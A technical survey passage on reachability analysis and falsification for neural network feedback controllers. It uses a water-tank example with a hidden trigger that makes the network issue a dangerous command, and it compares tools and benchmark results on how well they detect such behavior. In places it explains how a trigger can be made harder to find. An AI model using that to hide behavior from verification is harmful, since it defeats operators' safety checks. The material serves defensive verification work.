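A neural network is harder to invert than the tank's formula because several inputs can lead to the same output. The tank's network with four ReLU units commands 20 at two levels, 6.9998 and 7.0202 m, one on each edge of the trigger region. Albool and Shoukry (2026) note in *BernBRS* that network preimages are often non-convex and split into separate parts.

Early methods avoid inverting the network. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses tools built for forward analysis to bound the command with linear functions of the state. It then solves linear optimization problems to enclose the states that could lead to the target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach for nonlinear plants, finding the lowest and highest value of each state variable from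 which the next state could lie in the target. These limits form a box that must contain every state that could lead to the target in one step.

Such a box is an outer approximation. No state outside it can reach the target, but some states inside it may not reach the target either. To find a failure, the analyst needs an inner approximation, which contains only states that lead to the target. *A New Strategy* obtains one by searching for the largest part of the box whose forward enclosure lies entirely within the target.

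Albool and Shoukry point out that keeping one box per time step can be conservative. For the tank it would be exact, because each step back gives a single band. But if the controller had a second trigger region from 7.50 to 7.52 m, one box would have to cover everything from 7.00 to 7.52 m, although only 4 cm of that is dangerous.

BernBRS handles separate parts by dividing the input space, and it computes inner and outer approximations at the same time. It works on networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. On an interval, the values of such a polynomial always lie between its smallest and largest coefficients, so bounds are quick to compute. Suppose the target is a command of at least 20. For each piece of the input space, the tool computes a lower and an upper linear bound on the command. Inputs where the lower bound is at least 20 belong to the inner approximation,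 and the tool discards inputs where the upper bound is below 20. The remaining inputs belong only to the outer approximation until the next split.

BernBRS can also split the range of an individual unit. Halving the range of every unit in a 400-unit network could produce 2⁴⁰⁰ pieces, so the tool estimates which splits would bring the two bounds closest together and makes only those. Albool and Shoukry applied it to a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, after combining the controller and a linear approximation of the plant into one network. The guarantee covers the combined network, and they relied on experiments to test how well it carries over to the simulator.

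*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* computes a set of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state it leads to some updates later, which removes the need to step backward. For the tank, the pairs of starting level and level at update 4 form a line segment as long as the normal command applies. Keeping only the pairs with a level between 7.00 and 7.02 m at update 4 leaves starting levels from 8.048 to 8.079 m. Restricting the starting level instead gives the forward reachable set.

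*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes states that may reach a set under some disturbance from states that must reach it under every disturbance. Suppose waves shift the tank's level by up to 5 mm per update. If the level is now between 7.217 and 7.250 m, it may be in the trigger region at the next update, but it must be there only if it is now between 7.228 and 7.239 m. A safety proof has to exclude every state that may reach the unsafe set. For a goal region, the analyst wants the states that must reach it.

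### Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

In the earlier sections, robustness was calculated for one run at a time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates, for every state at once, the lowest margin that a run starting there can have. The backward reachable set follows from these margins.

For the tank, let V₀(x) = 9 − x be the margin at level x. The lowest margin over the next k + 1 updates is then

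Vₖ₊₁(x) = min(9 − x, Vₖ(next level)).

At 7.008 m, the current margin is 1.992 m, but the next level is 9.508 m, so V₁ is −0.508. One update earlier, the level was 7.231 m and V₂ is also −0.508. At the start of the run, at 8.40 m, V₆ is −0.508, which is the robustness of the run. The dangerous states are those where V is zero or less.

For a plant that moves continuously, let ℓ(x) be a function that is zero or less exactly in the unsafe set. The value function V(x, t) is the lowest value of ℓ from time t to the horizon T under the worst disturbance. It solves

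min(∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V) = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x),

where H is the lowest rate at which any permitted disturbance can make V change as the state moves. Either V stays constant along the worst run, or the run has its smallest margin right now and V equals ℓ. The usual way to solve the equation is to step backward in time on a grid of states.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to controllers that act on imperfect measurements. It combines plant, sensors and controller into one system whose only inputs are disturbances and measurement errors. In one experiment, a neural network steers a rover around an obstacle, with measurement errors of up to 0.5 m in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. For every grid point, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the network's command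 over all measurements consistent with these errors. The grid points are at most about 0.2 m apart, so the boxes of possible measurements overlap and leave no gaps where a narrow trigger region in the network could be missed.

Lin and colleagues compared the resulting backward reachable set with the one from NNV, which uses star sets. NNV's set had 1.9 times the volume at a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times at 2.5 seconds. The grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

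In a second rover experiment, the controller looks up commands on a grid, so Lin and colleagues could find the worst measurement error exactly. They also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state, but these runs missed many unsafe states that the value function identified. The exact calculation gives the sequence of errors that causes a collision, which is a concrete counterexample. For the neural network controller, the calculation relies on bounds on the command, so a state with a negative value may still be safe.

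In a third experiment, a neural network estimates an airplane's position on the taxiway from camera images. Lin and colleagues proved that the airplane stays on the runway if the estimation errors are within a bound that held for 99.68 percent of the test images. A trigger hidden in the image network could cause larger errors on a few images, and the proof does not cover those cases.

Their equation also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, which gives the wrong answer for the tank, as the previous section showed. An analyst would instead have to use the formula for Vₖ, which follows the controller's actual updates.

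The grid becomes too large for plants with many state variables, so DeepReach replaces it with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. *ConDR* (2026) explains why overestimating V is more harmful than underestimating it. An overestimate can make unsafe states pass as safe, while an underestimate marks some safe states as unsafe.

The tank example shows how the more harmful error could arise. With one update left, V is about 1.97 at 7.03 m and −0.51 at 7.01 m. A network trained on randomly chosen levels would get few examples from a band 2 cm wide and would probably smooth over the drop, making the learned value too high at the levels that matter most.

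### Using reachable sets to direct a falsification tool

Reachable sets can also direct a search by simulation. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, apply this idea to systems in which the controller is ordinary code and a neural network models the plant. Each pass through the code follows one of k branches, so there are kᴴ possible sequences of branches over H control periods. RampoNN deals with them in four steps:

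1. A constraint solver finds the lowest and highest command that each branch can produce.
2. The tool builds up sequences of branches one period at a time. For each partial sequence, it encloses the plant's possible states and calculates bounds on the robustness.
3. If the lowest possible robustness is positive, the tool discards the sequence and all its continuations. If the highest is negative, it records the sequence as unsafe. Otherwise it continues with every branch that the enclosed states can trigger.
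4. S-TaLiRo searches the remaining sequences for a start and a series of inputs that break the requirement.

In the second step, RampoNN turns the STL requirement into a network that computes robustness and attaches it to the plant model. Both networks use Bernstein polynomials. Robustness is computed with minimum and maximum operations, which have corners, so the tool approximates them with polynomials and widens the bounds to cover the error.

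One test system is a water tank run by a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that operates pumps and valves. The code has four branches, which fill the tank when the level is below 7 and drain it when the level is above 7. The level must not exceed 8 for 30 seconds. Over ten control periods, there are about a million possible sequences of branches. The other test system is a car engine whose controller also has four branches.

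Tsujio and colleagues compared RampoNN with three alternatives, with a limit of 3 hours per run and horizons of 2 to 10 control periods:

- S-TaLiRo alone, searching all the sequences, ran out of time before it found any violation that requires a long sequence.
- Rampo, an earlier tool without neural networks, combined with S-TaLiRo, went through all the sequences but found fewer violations.
- A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks could rule out almost nothing, because its bounds were too loose, and found no violations in time.

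RampoNN found the most violations and was the only method to find the deeply nested ones in the engine at a horizon of 10. Tsujio and colleagues report an acceleration of up to 98.27 percent but do not name the baseline. If this means that the running time fell by that much, RampoNN was up to about 58 times as fast.

The comparison with ReLU networks needs some caution because better training might have given them tighter bounds. On the water tank, which has a single state variable, the smallest ReLU network had an error 24 times that of the Bernstein network with the same layers, which is surprising for such a simple plant. Tsujio and colleagues also write that the reachable set of the largest Bernstein network for the engine was only 19 percent larger than the set they found by sampling, but their table shows that it was 1,901 percent larger, or 20 times as large. The ReLU network with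 the same layers was still far worse, with a reachable set about 18,700 times as large as the one found by sampling.

RampoNN's first step discards the connection between command and state, which can cause false alarms like those in the invented tank example. The method therefore works better for code with many branches that each produce a narrow range of commands.

Hidden behavior is easier to find in ordinary code than in a neural network. If someone wrote the hidden command into the tank's code, it would have its own branch, and the solver would find the command of 25 however narrow the trigger region was. A neural network has no comparable list of branches to check.

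Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. In 40 seconds, RampoNN found a violation in the first version, which had a single branch. They added a branch that slows the car above a speed of 80, and about a minute of analysis showed that switching between the two branches caused a new violation. A 17-minute analysis of the third version, which had four branches, found no violation. They write that the bounds proved all the sequences safe, but also that S-TaLiRo searched a few uncertain ones without finding a violation. That search does not prove the uncertain sequences safe.

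## How coverage changes with the number of state variables

Splitting the tank's starting range narrows down the hidden command within a few dozen set computations, but the tank has only one state variable. The plants in the 2026 competition for neural network controllers have up to twelve. Each additional variable enlarges the space in which a trigger region can lie, and the computation needed to search that space grows much faster for some methods than for others.

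### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage can mean how densely simulated runs fill the space, a statistical bound on the share of runs that fail, or a region in which a proof rules out every failure. Suppose an engineer simulates the tank from 1,500 starting levels between 0 and 9 m and sees no violation. If the starts are evenly spaced, neighboring starts are 6 mm apart, so no band of failing levels can be much wider than that. If the starts were drawn at random, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.2 percent of all starts fail, but those could be anywhere in the range. The proof for levels from 0 to 6 m rules out every failure in that range, however narrow the band.

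The same 1,500 runs cover the state space far more thinly when there are more variables. Spread evenly, they give between three and four values per variable with six variables, and fewer than two with twelve.

### How many random starts it takes

Let p be the share of permitted starts that lead to a violation. One random start misses them with probability 1 − p, and N independent starts all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of starts for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit:

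N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is about 3/p. If the dangerous starting states span 5 percent of the range of each of n variables, p is 0.05ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how much of each range a region must span for 1,500 random runs to hit it with the same probability.

| Variables | Share p | Random starts needed | Span per variable for 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59 | 0.2% |
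| 2 | 0.0025 | 1,197 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 479,000 | 21% |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 35% |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 60% |

At a million simulations per second, the search in twelve variables would take about 390 years. With the falsification competition's budget of 1,500 runs, a random search reliably finds only unsafe regions that span more than half of every variable's range.

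Coverage depends on how many of the quantities the search varies affect the violation, and this number can differ from the number of state variables. One falsification benchmark simulates an F-16 fighter with 16 continuous variables, but the search varies only the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. For the line of five cars, it varies 40 numbers. Searching for a trigger that depends on only two of a plant's twelve variables takes 1,197 random starts, the same as in a plant with two variables. Someone who inserts a trigger can make it harder to find by adding conditions on other variables, but each condition also makes it harder for the plant to reach the trigger region or for an outsider to present the trigger.

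A run also passes through many states, so it can reach the trigger region without starting there. A random start only has to land in the backward reachable set, which for the tank is about ten times as large as the trigger region.

To see how much this helps with more variables, suppose one network controls several identical tanks. The network issues the hidden command only if all levels are between 7.00 and 7.02 m at the same update. The table shows how many random starts are needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation.

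| Tanks | If only starts in the trigger region counted | Counting all starts that lead there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 136 |
| 2 | 607,000 | 42,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

Because each run passes through many states, the number of runs needed falls 10-fold for one tank, 14-fold for two and 22-fold for three. The reduction grows with the number of tanks because each update back in time widens the band of dangerous starting levels in every tank at once. Each additional tank still multiplies the number of runs by about 300. If a plant's normal behavior drives states apart, the bands narrow going back in time and the reduction shrinks.

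### Filling the space with runs

An engineer may want to estimate the whole reachable set as well as find a single violation. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculated how many runs this estimate takes. They measured its error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

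Guarantees for sampling methods usually concern probability instead. They limit the share of end states outside the estimate, which can be tiny even if the estimate misses the most important end states. If the tank starts between 0 and 9 m, the normal command takes it to a level between 0.5 and 8.6 m at the first update, but the 0.22 percent of starts in the trigger region end up between 9.50 and 9.52 m. An estimate of 0.5 to 8.6 m misses only 0.22 percent of the probability, but its Hausdorff error is 0.92 m and it leaves out every unsafe level the tank can reach.

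The theorem of Liu and colleagues uses these quantities:

- n is the number of state variables;
- R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set;
- r is the largest acceptable Hausdorff error;
- e^(LT) limits how much the motion can stretch the distance between two states over the horizon T.

They prove that a method based on N independent random runs will fail on at least one system in the class they study, with a probability above δ, if N is smaller than

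½ × (e^(LT) R / 2r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)).

Suppose the acceptable error is a twentieth of R, δ is 5 percent, and the motion barely stretches distances. The formula then gives about 1.15 × 10ⁿ runs, or 115 for two variables, 1.2 million for six and 1.2 trillion for twelve.

Liu and colleagues also prove how many runs are always enough to bring an estimate containing all the sampled end states within r of every reachable state. As r shrinks, the two numbers grow at the same rate, but for uniform sampling they differ by a factor of 2 × 8ⁿ times a logarithm. For six variables, 2 × 8ⁿ alone is about 500,000. The theorems show how quickly the number of runs grows, but an engineer can't use them to work out how many runs a particular plant needs.

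The second result also requires an initial set without thin spikes and a limit on how much the motion stretches distances. Hidden behavior makes that limit very large. With trigger edges 1 mm wide, the tank stretches distances about 2,700-fold in one update, which multiplies the sufficient number of runs by about 2,700 for one state variable and 7 million for two.

Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each joint has an angle and a speed, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables. For each arm, they measured how the Hausdorff error fell as they added runs. They compared random starts with adaptive starts, which a search picks using the end states found so far. Their fitted slopes imply that halving the error multiplies the number of runs by the factors below. The last column gives the factor for the theorem's worst case.

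| State variables | Random starts | Adaptive starts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 | 64 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 | 256 |

The arms are easier than the worst case, but the number of runs needed for a better estimate still rises steeply with each added link. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Their slopes suggest it does somewhat more, because its advantage widened as the number of runs grew. They also note that their lower bound doesn't apply to adaptive sampling. However, the arms had an ordinary tracking controller without hidden behavior, so earlier runs gave useful hints about where to look next, and they may give no such hints around a trigger region.

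### Bounds on the share of failing runs

If N random runs contain no violation, the share of failing starts is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. For 1,500 runs the bound is 0.2 percent, and for 15,000 it is 0.02 percent. The bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes it attractive for large plants. But a region with 0.2 percent of the volume covers only 0.2 percent of the range when there is one variable, while with twelve variables it can be a box that spans 60 percent of every range.

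Engineers can also bound the reachable states themselves. Scenario optimization takes a family of shapes, such as boxes, and finds the smallest one that contains all the sampled states. It then bounds the probability ε that another random state falls outside. For a box in n variables, which has 2n faces, ε is the value for which

P(at most 2n − 1 successes in N trials with success probability ε) = 0.05.

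With 1,500 samples, ε is about 0.5 percent for two variables, 1.2 percent for six and 2.2 percent for twelve. The guarantee weakens slowly as variables are added, because describing a box takes only two numbers per variable.

Conformal prediction scores each run in a calibration set by how far it strays from a prediction. With 99 calibration runs, a new run from the same distribution has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring above all of them. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares a version of conformal prediction whose guarantee is conditional on the calibration data with a version of scenario optimization that may discard samples. With matching parameters, the two methods produce identical sets, so switching from one to the other doesn't increase coverage. Their guarantees differ only in interpretation, with the conformal guarantee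 concerning a new observation and the scenario guarantee concerning the error of the set the engineer has already computed.

Both guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the samples. This can be reasonable for accidental failures if the engineer samples from normal operation. A failing share of 0.2 percent would then mean about two failures in 1,000 runs. The assumption doesn't hold if someone chooses the conditions deliberately. An attacker who can set the tank's starting level will pick 8.40 m every time, however rare that level is in normal operation.

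Estimates from random runs can also appear to have settled when they have not. In the rover experiment of Lin and colleagues, the random runs that missed many unsafe states gave stable estimates within the first tenth of the samples. A collision may require a particular sequence of errors in position and heading, so each time step adds three more error values, two for position and one for heading, that must all fall in harmful ranges.

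### Part-X and its volume bounds

Part-X, from the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to estimate both how large the failing share is and where the failures lie. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe the procedure, which takes the following form with the settings used in the competition:

1. Simulate 20 runs spread over the search space and fit a Gaussian process that predicts robustness. Then add 20 runs where the model expects the largest improvement on the lowest robustness so far.
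2. Use the model to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the smallest robustness in the space and a cautious upper estimate of the largest.
3. If the lower estimate is above zero, mark the space as satisfying the requirement. If the upper estimate is below zero, mark it as violating.
4. Otherwise, cut the space in half along a randomly chosen variable and repeat the procedure for each piece. Stop cutting along a variable once the piece spans only 0.1 percent of its range.
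5. Keep adding some runs to the marked pieces, mainly where the model considers a violation most likely, and withdraw a mark if the new runs contradict it.

The method estimates the failing share of the space by dividing the volume of the pieces marked as violating by the total volume. It assumes only that robustness is locally continuous, and fitting a separate model to each piece helps it handle jumps in robustness elsewhere.

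Part-X can still miss a narrow trigger region. If the tank starts between 0 and 8.5 m, Part-X places one of its first 20 runs in each twentieth of this range. About two times in three, none of these runs leads to the hidden command. In that case, the robustness values lie on a simple curve that never falls below 0.5, so Part-X's model would probably mark the whole range as satisfying the requirement, although 1.9 percent of the starts fail.

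More variables make it harder to isolate a region. Each undecided piece needs at least 20 new runs, so the competition budget of 2,000 runs is enough for at most 100 undecided pieces. Halving each of seven variables once produces 128 pieces.

Khandait and colleagues list Part-X's 95 percent bounds on the failing share for the 2026 competition, carried over from 2025, but do not analyze them in depth. The random baseline gives a rough check, because the fraction of random runs that violate a requirement also estimates the failing share. The table compares the bounds with this estimate for five requirements under the fixed input rules. Part-X found violations of each requirement in all ten attempts.

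| Requirement | Part-X's bounds | Violations in random runs |
|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 | 0 to 0.056% | 0 in 15,000 |
| AT54: fourth gear held for 2.5 seconds | 0 to 7.7% | 10 in 479 (2.1%) |
| AT52: second gear held for 2.5 seconds | 0 to 0 | 10 in 741 (1.3%) |
| CCx: all five cars more than 7.5 apart | 0 to 0 | 6 in 8,380 (0.07%) |
| CC1: last two cars at most 40 apart | 28% to 89% | 10 in 164 (6%) |

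The bounds for AT1 and AT54 are compatible with the random runs. The upper bounds of zero for AT52 and CCx contradict the violations that Part-X itself found. Violations of AT52 aren't rare, since random sampling finds one about every 74 runs. The lower bound for CC1 is too high, at more than four times the share of violations in the random runs. For the cars, the rules fix the signal format completely, so both methods searched the same space. For the gearbox, the rules only limit how often the pedal signals may jump, so the two methods may have used different formats.

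Part-X reported an upper bound of zero in nine cases across both sets of input rules. In three of them (AT52 under the fixed rules and CCx under both), Part-X had itself found violations. In five others, other tools found violations in 2026. The ninth is the steam condenser under the free rules, where FReaK found a violation in 2025. Under the free rules, another tool's violation may have a signal shape that Part-X never searched, so it doesn't strictly refute the bound.

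That explanation doesn't apply to the F-16 model, which has no input signal and only three starting angles to search. Part-X found no violation in ten attempts, while every other entry with a result reported one in all ten. The independent checker doesn't support this model yet, so it can't confirm those violations. If they are genuine, the bound failed with only three variables to search.

Some of the zeros may arise because Part-X's volume estimate includes only pieces where the model predicts a violation throughout. Violations scattered thinly over a 40-dimensional space may never fill a whole piece. An engineer would do better to rely on the simple bound from random runs.

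### Regions that proofs cover

For a proof, coverage depends on the initial set. Sasaki and colleagues report results for three plants with six or twelve state variables:

| Plant | Initial set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control, 6 variables | Each variable in an interval 0.01 wide | Safe, 5.2 s | Safe, 3.2 s | Safe, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | Six within ±0.4, six exactly 0 | Safe, 33 s | Safe, 3,466 s | Unknown, 9.5 s |
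| Airplane, 12 variables | Six from 0 to 1, six exactly 0 | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s |

In the attitude benchmark, a network controls the rotation of a rigid body for 3 seconds. The state consists of three rotation speeds and three numbers that describe the orientation. The proofs take only seconds, but they cover a box only 0.01 wide in each variable. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in every variable would take 200⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹³ such boxes. At 3.2 seconds each, the proofs would take about 6.5 million years. The benchmark requires only this one box, so the tools may be able to handle much larger ones, but the published results don't show how the controller behaves anywhere else.

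The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and still be there after 5 seconds. Its initial set is much wider, spanning 0.8 in each of three position and three velocity variables. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor meets this requirement from every state in the set, a much stronger guarantee than random sampling could provide. If a dangerous region spanned 5 percent of each of the six ranges, a random search would need about 190 million runs to find it with 95 percent probability.

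The quadrotor's three angles and three rotation rates all start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a start with even a slight tilt. The initial set has no volume in the twelve-variable state space. The proof would still hold if the controller had a hidden command that requires an initial tilt larger than any the quadrotor reaches during these 5 seconds.

JuliaReach's enclosure was too loose for the full initial set, in which each of the six variables varies by ±0.4, but the tool succeeded when they varied by ±0.004. The smaller set is 1/100 as wide in each variable, so it has 10⁻¹² of the volume.

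The airplane's initial set is the widest of the three, and a single run was enough to show a violation. The requirement limits the airplane's sideways position and three angles to between −1 and 1. Since the angles can start at 1, some starts have no margin. JuliaReach's violating run starts from the highest corner of the initial set and leaves the permitted range of sideways positions. The violation therefore shows that the initial set is too large for this controller, but it gives little evidence about whether a tool could find a narrow hidden region in twelve variables.

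### How splitting and grids scale

Splitting also takes more computation as variables are added, but the amount grows more slowly than for random search. Suppose the enclosures are tight enough that only pieces touching a dangerous box-shaped region remain undecided. As long as the pieces are wider than the region, it can touch at most two of them along each of the n variables, so at most 2ⁿ pieces are undecided. Cutting these in half along one variable produces at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ new pieces to analyze. Halving the pieces once along every variable therefore takes at most n × 2ⁿ⁺¹ set computations. For one variable, this limit is four, as in the tank example.

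After four such rounds, each remaining piece spans a sixteenth of each variable's range. The table compares the computation this takes with that of a random search for a region that spans 5 percent of each range.

| Variables | Set computations, at most | Random starts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1,197 |
| 4 | 512 | 479,000 |
| 6 | 3,072 | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 12 | 393,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

A set computation takes longer than a simulation, but from about four variables on, the gap in the table is large enough to outweigh this. Halving the region's width in every variable widens the gap further, because it adds one round of splitting and multiplies the number of random starts by 2ⁿ.

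Real enclosures are looser, so tools also have to split where there is no danger. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, although the controller is safe throughout the initial set. It divided the three position variables into eight parts each and one velocity into two, and did not split the other two velocities. Dividing all six variables into eight parts each would have produced 262,144 pieces, which would take about ten days at the same average time per piece. The running time therefore depends heavily on how well a tool, or the engineer who configures it, chooses the variables to split.

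Additional variables are the biggest problem for Hamilton-Jacobi methods that store a value for every point on a grid. Lin and colleagues used 100 grid points for each of the rover's three state variables, so their grid had a million points. At the same resolution, six variables would take 10¹² points, or 4 terabytes of memory for one set of values at 4 bytes each, and twelve would take 10²⁴ points.

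## How coverage changes with the time horizon

A longer time horizon makes both kinds of analysis harder. In a proof, approximation errors carry over from one control period to the next and can build up until the enclosure of the reachable states is useless. A search by simulation has no such errors, but longer runs take more numbers to describe, and runs that are too short can end before anything goes wrong.

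### How an enclosure grows

Suppose the tank's level starts between 8.0 and 8.1 m and its controller has no hidden command. If an analysis bounds the level and the command separately, its interval for the level gets 10% wider with each update, while the true range of levels gets 10% narrower.

| Updates | Width of the true set | Width of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 3.5 cm | 26 cm |
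| 20 | 1.2 cm | 67 cm |
| 50 | 0.5 mm | 11.7 m |

At update 46, the enclosure's upper bound exceeds 9 m and the analysis raises an alarm, although every actual level is within 3 cm of 5 m.

Errors in the plant model build up in the same way. Tsujio and colleagues, who use a neural network as the plant model, enlarge the reachable set at every step by the largest error that network can make. If that error were 5 mm in either direction, it would add 1 cm to the tank's interval at each update. These additions never total more than 10 cm with a factor of 0.9, but they total 11.6 m after 50 updates with a factor of 1.1.

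When the plant or network has a curved response, the error of a straight-line approximation also depends on the width of the set, and doubling the width makes the error about four times as large. Suppose that at each update the true motion multiplies the width by 0.9 and the approximation adds 0.1w², with w in meters. The shrinking and the error balance at a width of 1 m. An enclosure that starts 0.9 m wide shrinks toward zero, however long the horizon. One that starts 1.1 m wide grows to 1.3 m after 10 updates, 2.3 m after 20 and more than 350 m after 29.

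Xie and Alanwar observed a similar threshold on the TORA benchmark, in which a swinging weight steadies a cart on a spring. They widened the starting set to a multiple of its published width and counted the control updates before the enclosure's size passed a fixed limit. The published horizon is ten updates.

| Starting set, relative to the published width | Taylor polynomials | Chebyshev polynomials |
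|---|---|---|
| 102 times | fewer than 10 | at least 10 |
| 76 times | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| 52 times | 32 | 40 |
| 40 times | more than 640 | more than 640 |

Both methods use degree-4 polynomials here. A set 40 times the published width does not fail at any horizon tested, but one only 30 percent wider fails within 40 updates.

The first few updates give little indication of how much an enclosure will widen later. With a starting set 82 times the published width, the Taylor enclosure was at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev enclosure for the first five updates. It was 2.2 times as wide at update 8 and 3.6 times as wide at update 9. At update 10, the Taylor enclosure's width reached 196, while the Chebyshev enclosure's was less than 16.

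### What slows the growth

If the analysis writes the tank's command as a formula in the level, it keeps the dependency between them, and the enclosure is exact and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per update. In larger systems, every approximation adds an error term. The quadrotor's network has three layers of 64 units, so if each unit added one term per update, the description would gain 9,600 terms over the benchmark's 50 control periods. Tools therefore occasionally merge small terms into a box, which discards some of the dependencies each time.

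Curved sets and higher-degree polynomials reduce the error of each step, but they can't recover the precision lost when the tool simplifies the set. Xie and Alanwar tested two kinds of polynomial on a system whose controller blends two modes. From degree 8 on, both kinds failed at about the same width of the starting set. The enclosures exploded once the box carried from step to step was about 1 wide, although the true states stayed within that width and eventually converged to a point. As future work, they propose storing a matrix with the box so that the box can turn with the set.

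Rotation can inflate the computed set because an upright box around a turned square is larger than the square. If a closed loop turns a square set by 45 degrees per update, the set is back where it started after eight updates. But an analysis that draws a new upright box at every update ends up with a box 16 times as wide as the original square.

Splitting only the initial set, and not splitting again during the run, does little to prevent false alarms over a long horizon. When the level and command are bounded separately, each halving of the tank's starting interval delays the false alarm by about seven updates, so avoiding an alarm for 500 updates would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ pieces.

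The analysis can instead cut the current interval into n equal pieces at every update, advance each piece, and join the results into one interval again. Each update then multiplies the width by 0.9 + 0.2/n, which is 1.1 without cutting, exactly 1 with two pieces and about 0.97 with three. Three pieces per update keep the enclosure shrinking, but 500 updates then require 1,500 set computations. With several state variables, the analysis has to cut along each of them, and joining the pieces into a box discards the relationships between the variables.

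A tool approximates the plant's motion in small time steps. With a fourth-order method, the error per step is proportional to the fifth power of the step length. Halving the step length cuts the error per step to 1/32 but doubles the number of steps, so the total error falls to about 1/16. However, more steps can make the result worse if the tool draws a new box after each one. In the turning example, a full turn makes the box about 200 times as wide in 36 steps of 10 degrees, compared with 16 times in eight steps of 45 degrees.

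Shorter integration steps also do nothing about the error in the command, because the controller holds the command constant for the whole period.

### Horizon and starting width in the 2026 benchmarks

The problems with the most state variables were not the hardest for the verification tools in the 2026 competition. The table shows five problems from the report by Sasaki and colleagues, with a dash where a tool has no result.

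| Problem | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Safe | Safe | Unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Safe for a smaller initial set | Unknown | – |

CROWN-Reach's entry for the cart-pole appears under the name "Balancing", which is presumably the same benchmark.

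In the cart-pole problem, the controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. The cart's position and the pole's angle both start within ±0.1. From second 8 on, the position, the angle and the pole's angular speed must all stay within ±0.001. The enclosure of the position and angle must therefore shrink by a factor of 100 in 400 periods, or about 1.1 percent per period on average.

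Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of the control steps makes the methods more conservative. CORA's result shows that the width of the starting set also matters. With each range cut to 40 percent, CORA completed the proof over the same 500 periods in 227 seconds. Covering the full set with pieces of that size would take three per variable, or 81 in total, and about five hours if each proof took equally long. The competition report describes no such attempt, and the proofs might fail for pieces further from the balanced position.

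The report gives two explanations for why no tool has solved the docking benchmark for its full initial set. The first, given with CORA's results, is that the reachable set "explodes over time". The second is the nonlinear speed limit, given in the discussion of open challenges, which also describes the plant and the controller as fairly simple.

JuliaReach's partial proof gives some support to the speed limit explanation. It covers all 40 periods, but only for starting speeds half as high as the benchmark's. At the closest starting distance, this raises the margin below the limit from 0.007 to 0.205, so a moderately loose enclosure no longer crosses the limit. However, halving the speeds also narrows the starting set, which slows the enclosure's growth. Running the tools on the full set with a more generous speed limit would distinguish the two explanations.

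### Longer runs in falsification

A falsification tool must choose an input signal for the entire run, so the list of numbers it searches over usually grows with the horizon. The table shows how many numbers describe one run under the competition's fixed input rules, based on Khandait and colleagues' descriptions.

| Benchmark | Horizon (s) | Numbers per run |
|---|---|---|
| Line of five cars | 100 | 40 |
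| Steam condenser | 35 | 20 |
| Engine fuel control | 50 | 11 |
| Pacemaker | 10 | 5 |
| Levitating magnet | 40 | 3 |
| F-16 fighter | 15 | 3 |

For the five cars, each segment of the throttle and brake signals lasts 5 seconds, so doubling the horizon to 200 seconds would double the number of values to search over from 40 to 80. If a violation required every value to lie in one particular half of its range, a random search would need about 10¹² runs on average to find one with 40 values and 10²⁴ with 80.

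Real violations can be much easier to trigger. About 6 percent of random runs violate the requirement that the last two cars stay at most 40 apart, even though each run has 40 numbers.

The magnet's horizon is longer than the condenser's, but its list of input values is much shorter because each segment lasts over 13 seconds instead of 1.75. Long segments keep the search small but exclude any failure that needs a quick change of input. The F-16 model has no input signal, so a longer horizon would only make each simulation take longer.

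CRLFal chooses the input piece by piece, so it avoids a list of input values that grows with the horizon. Its network has the same number of weights for any horizon, although longer runs still take more simulation time.

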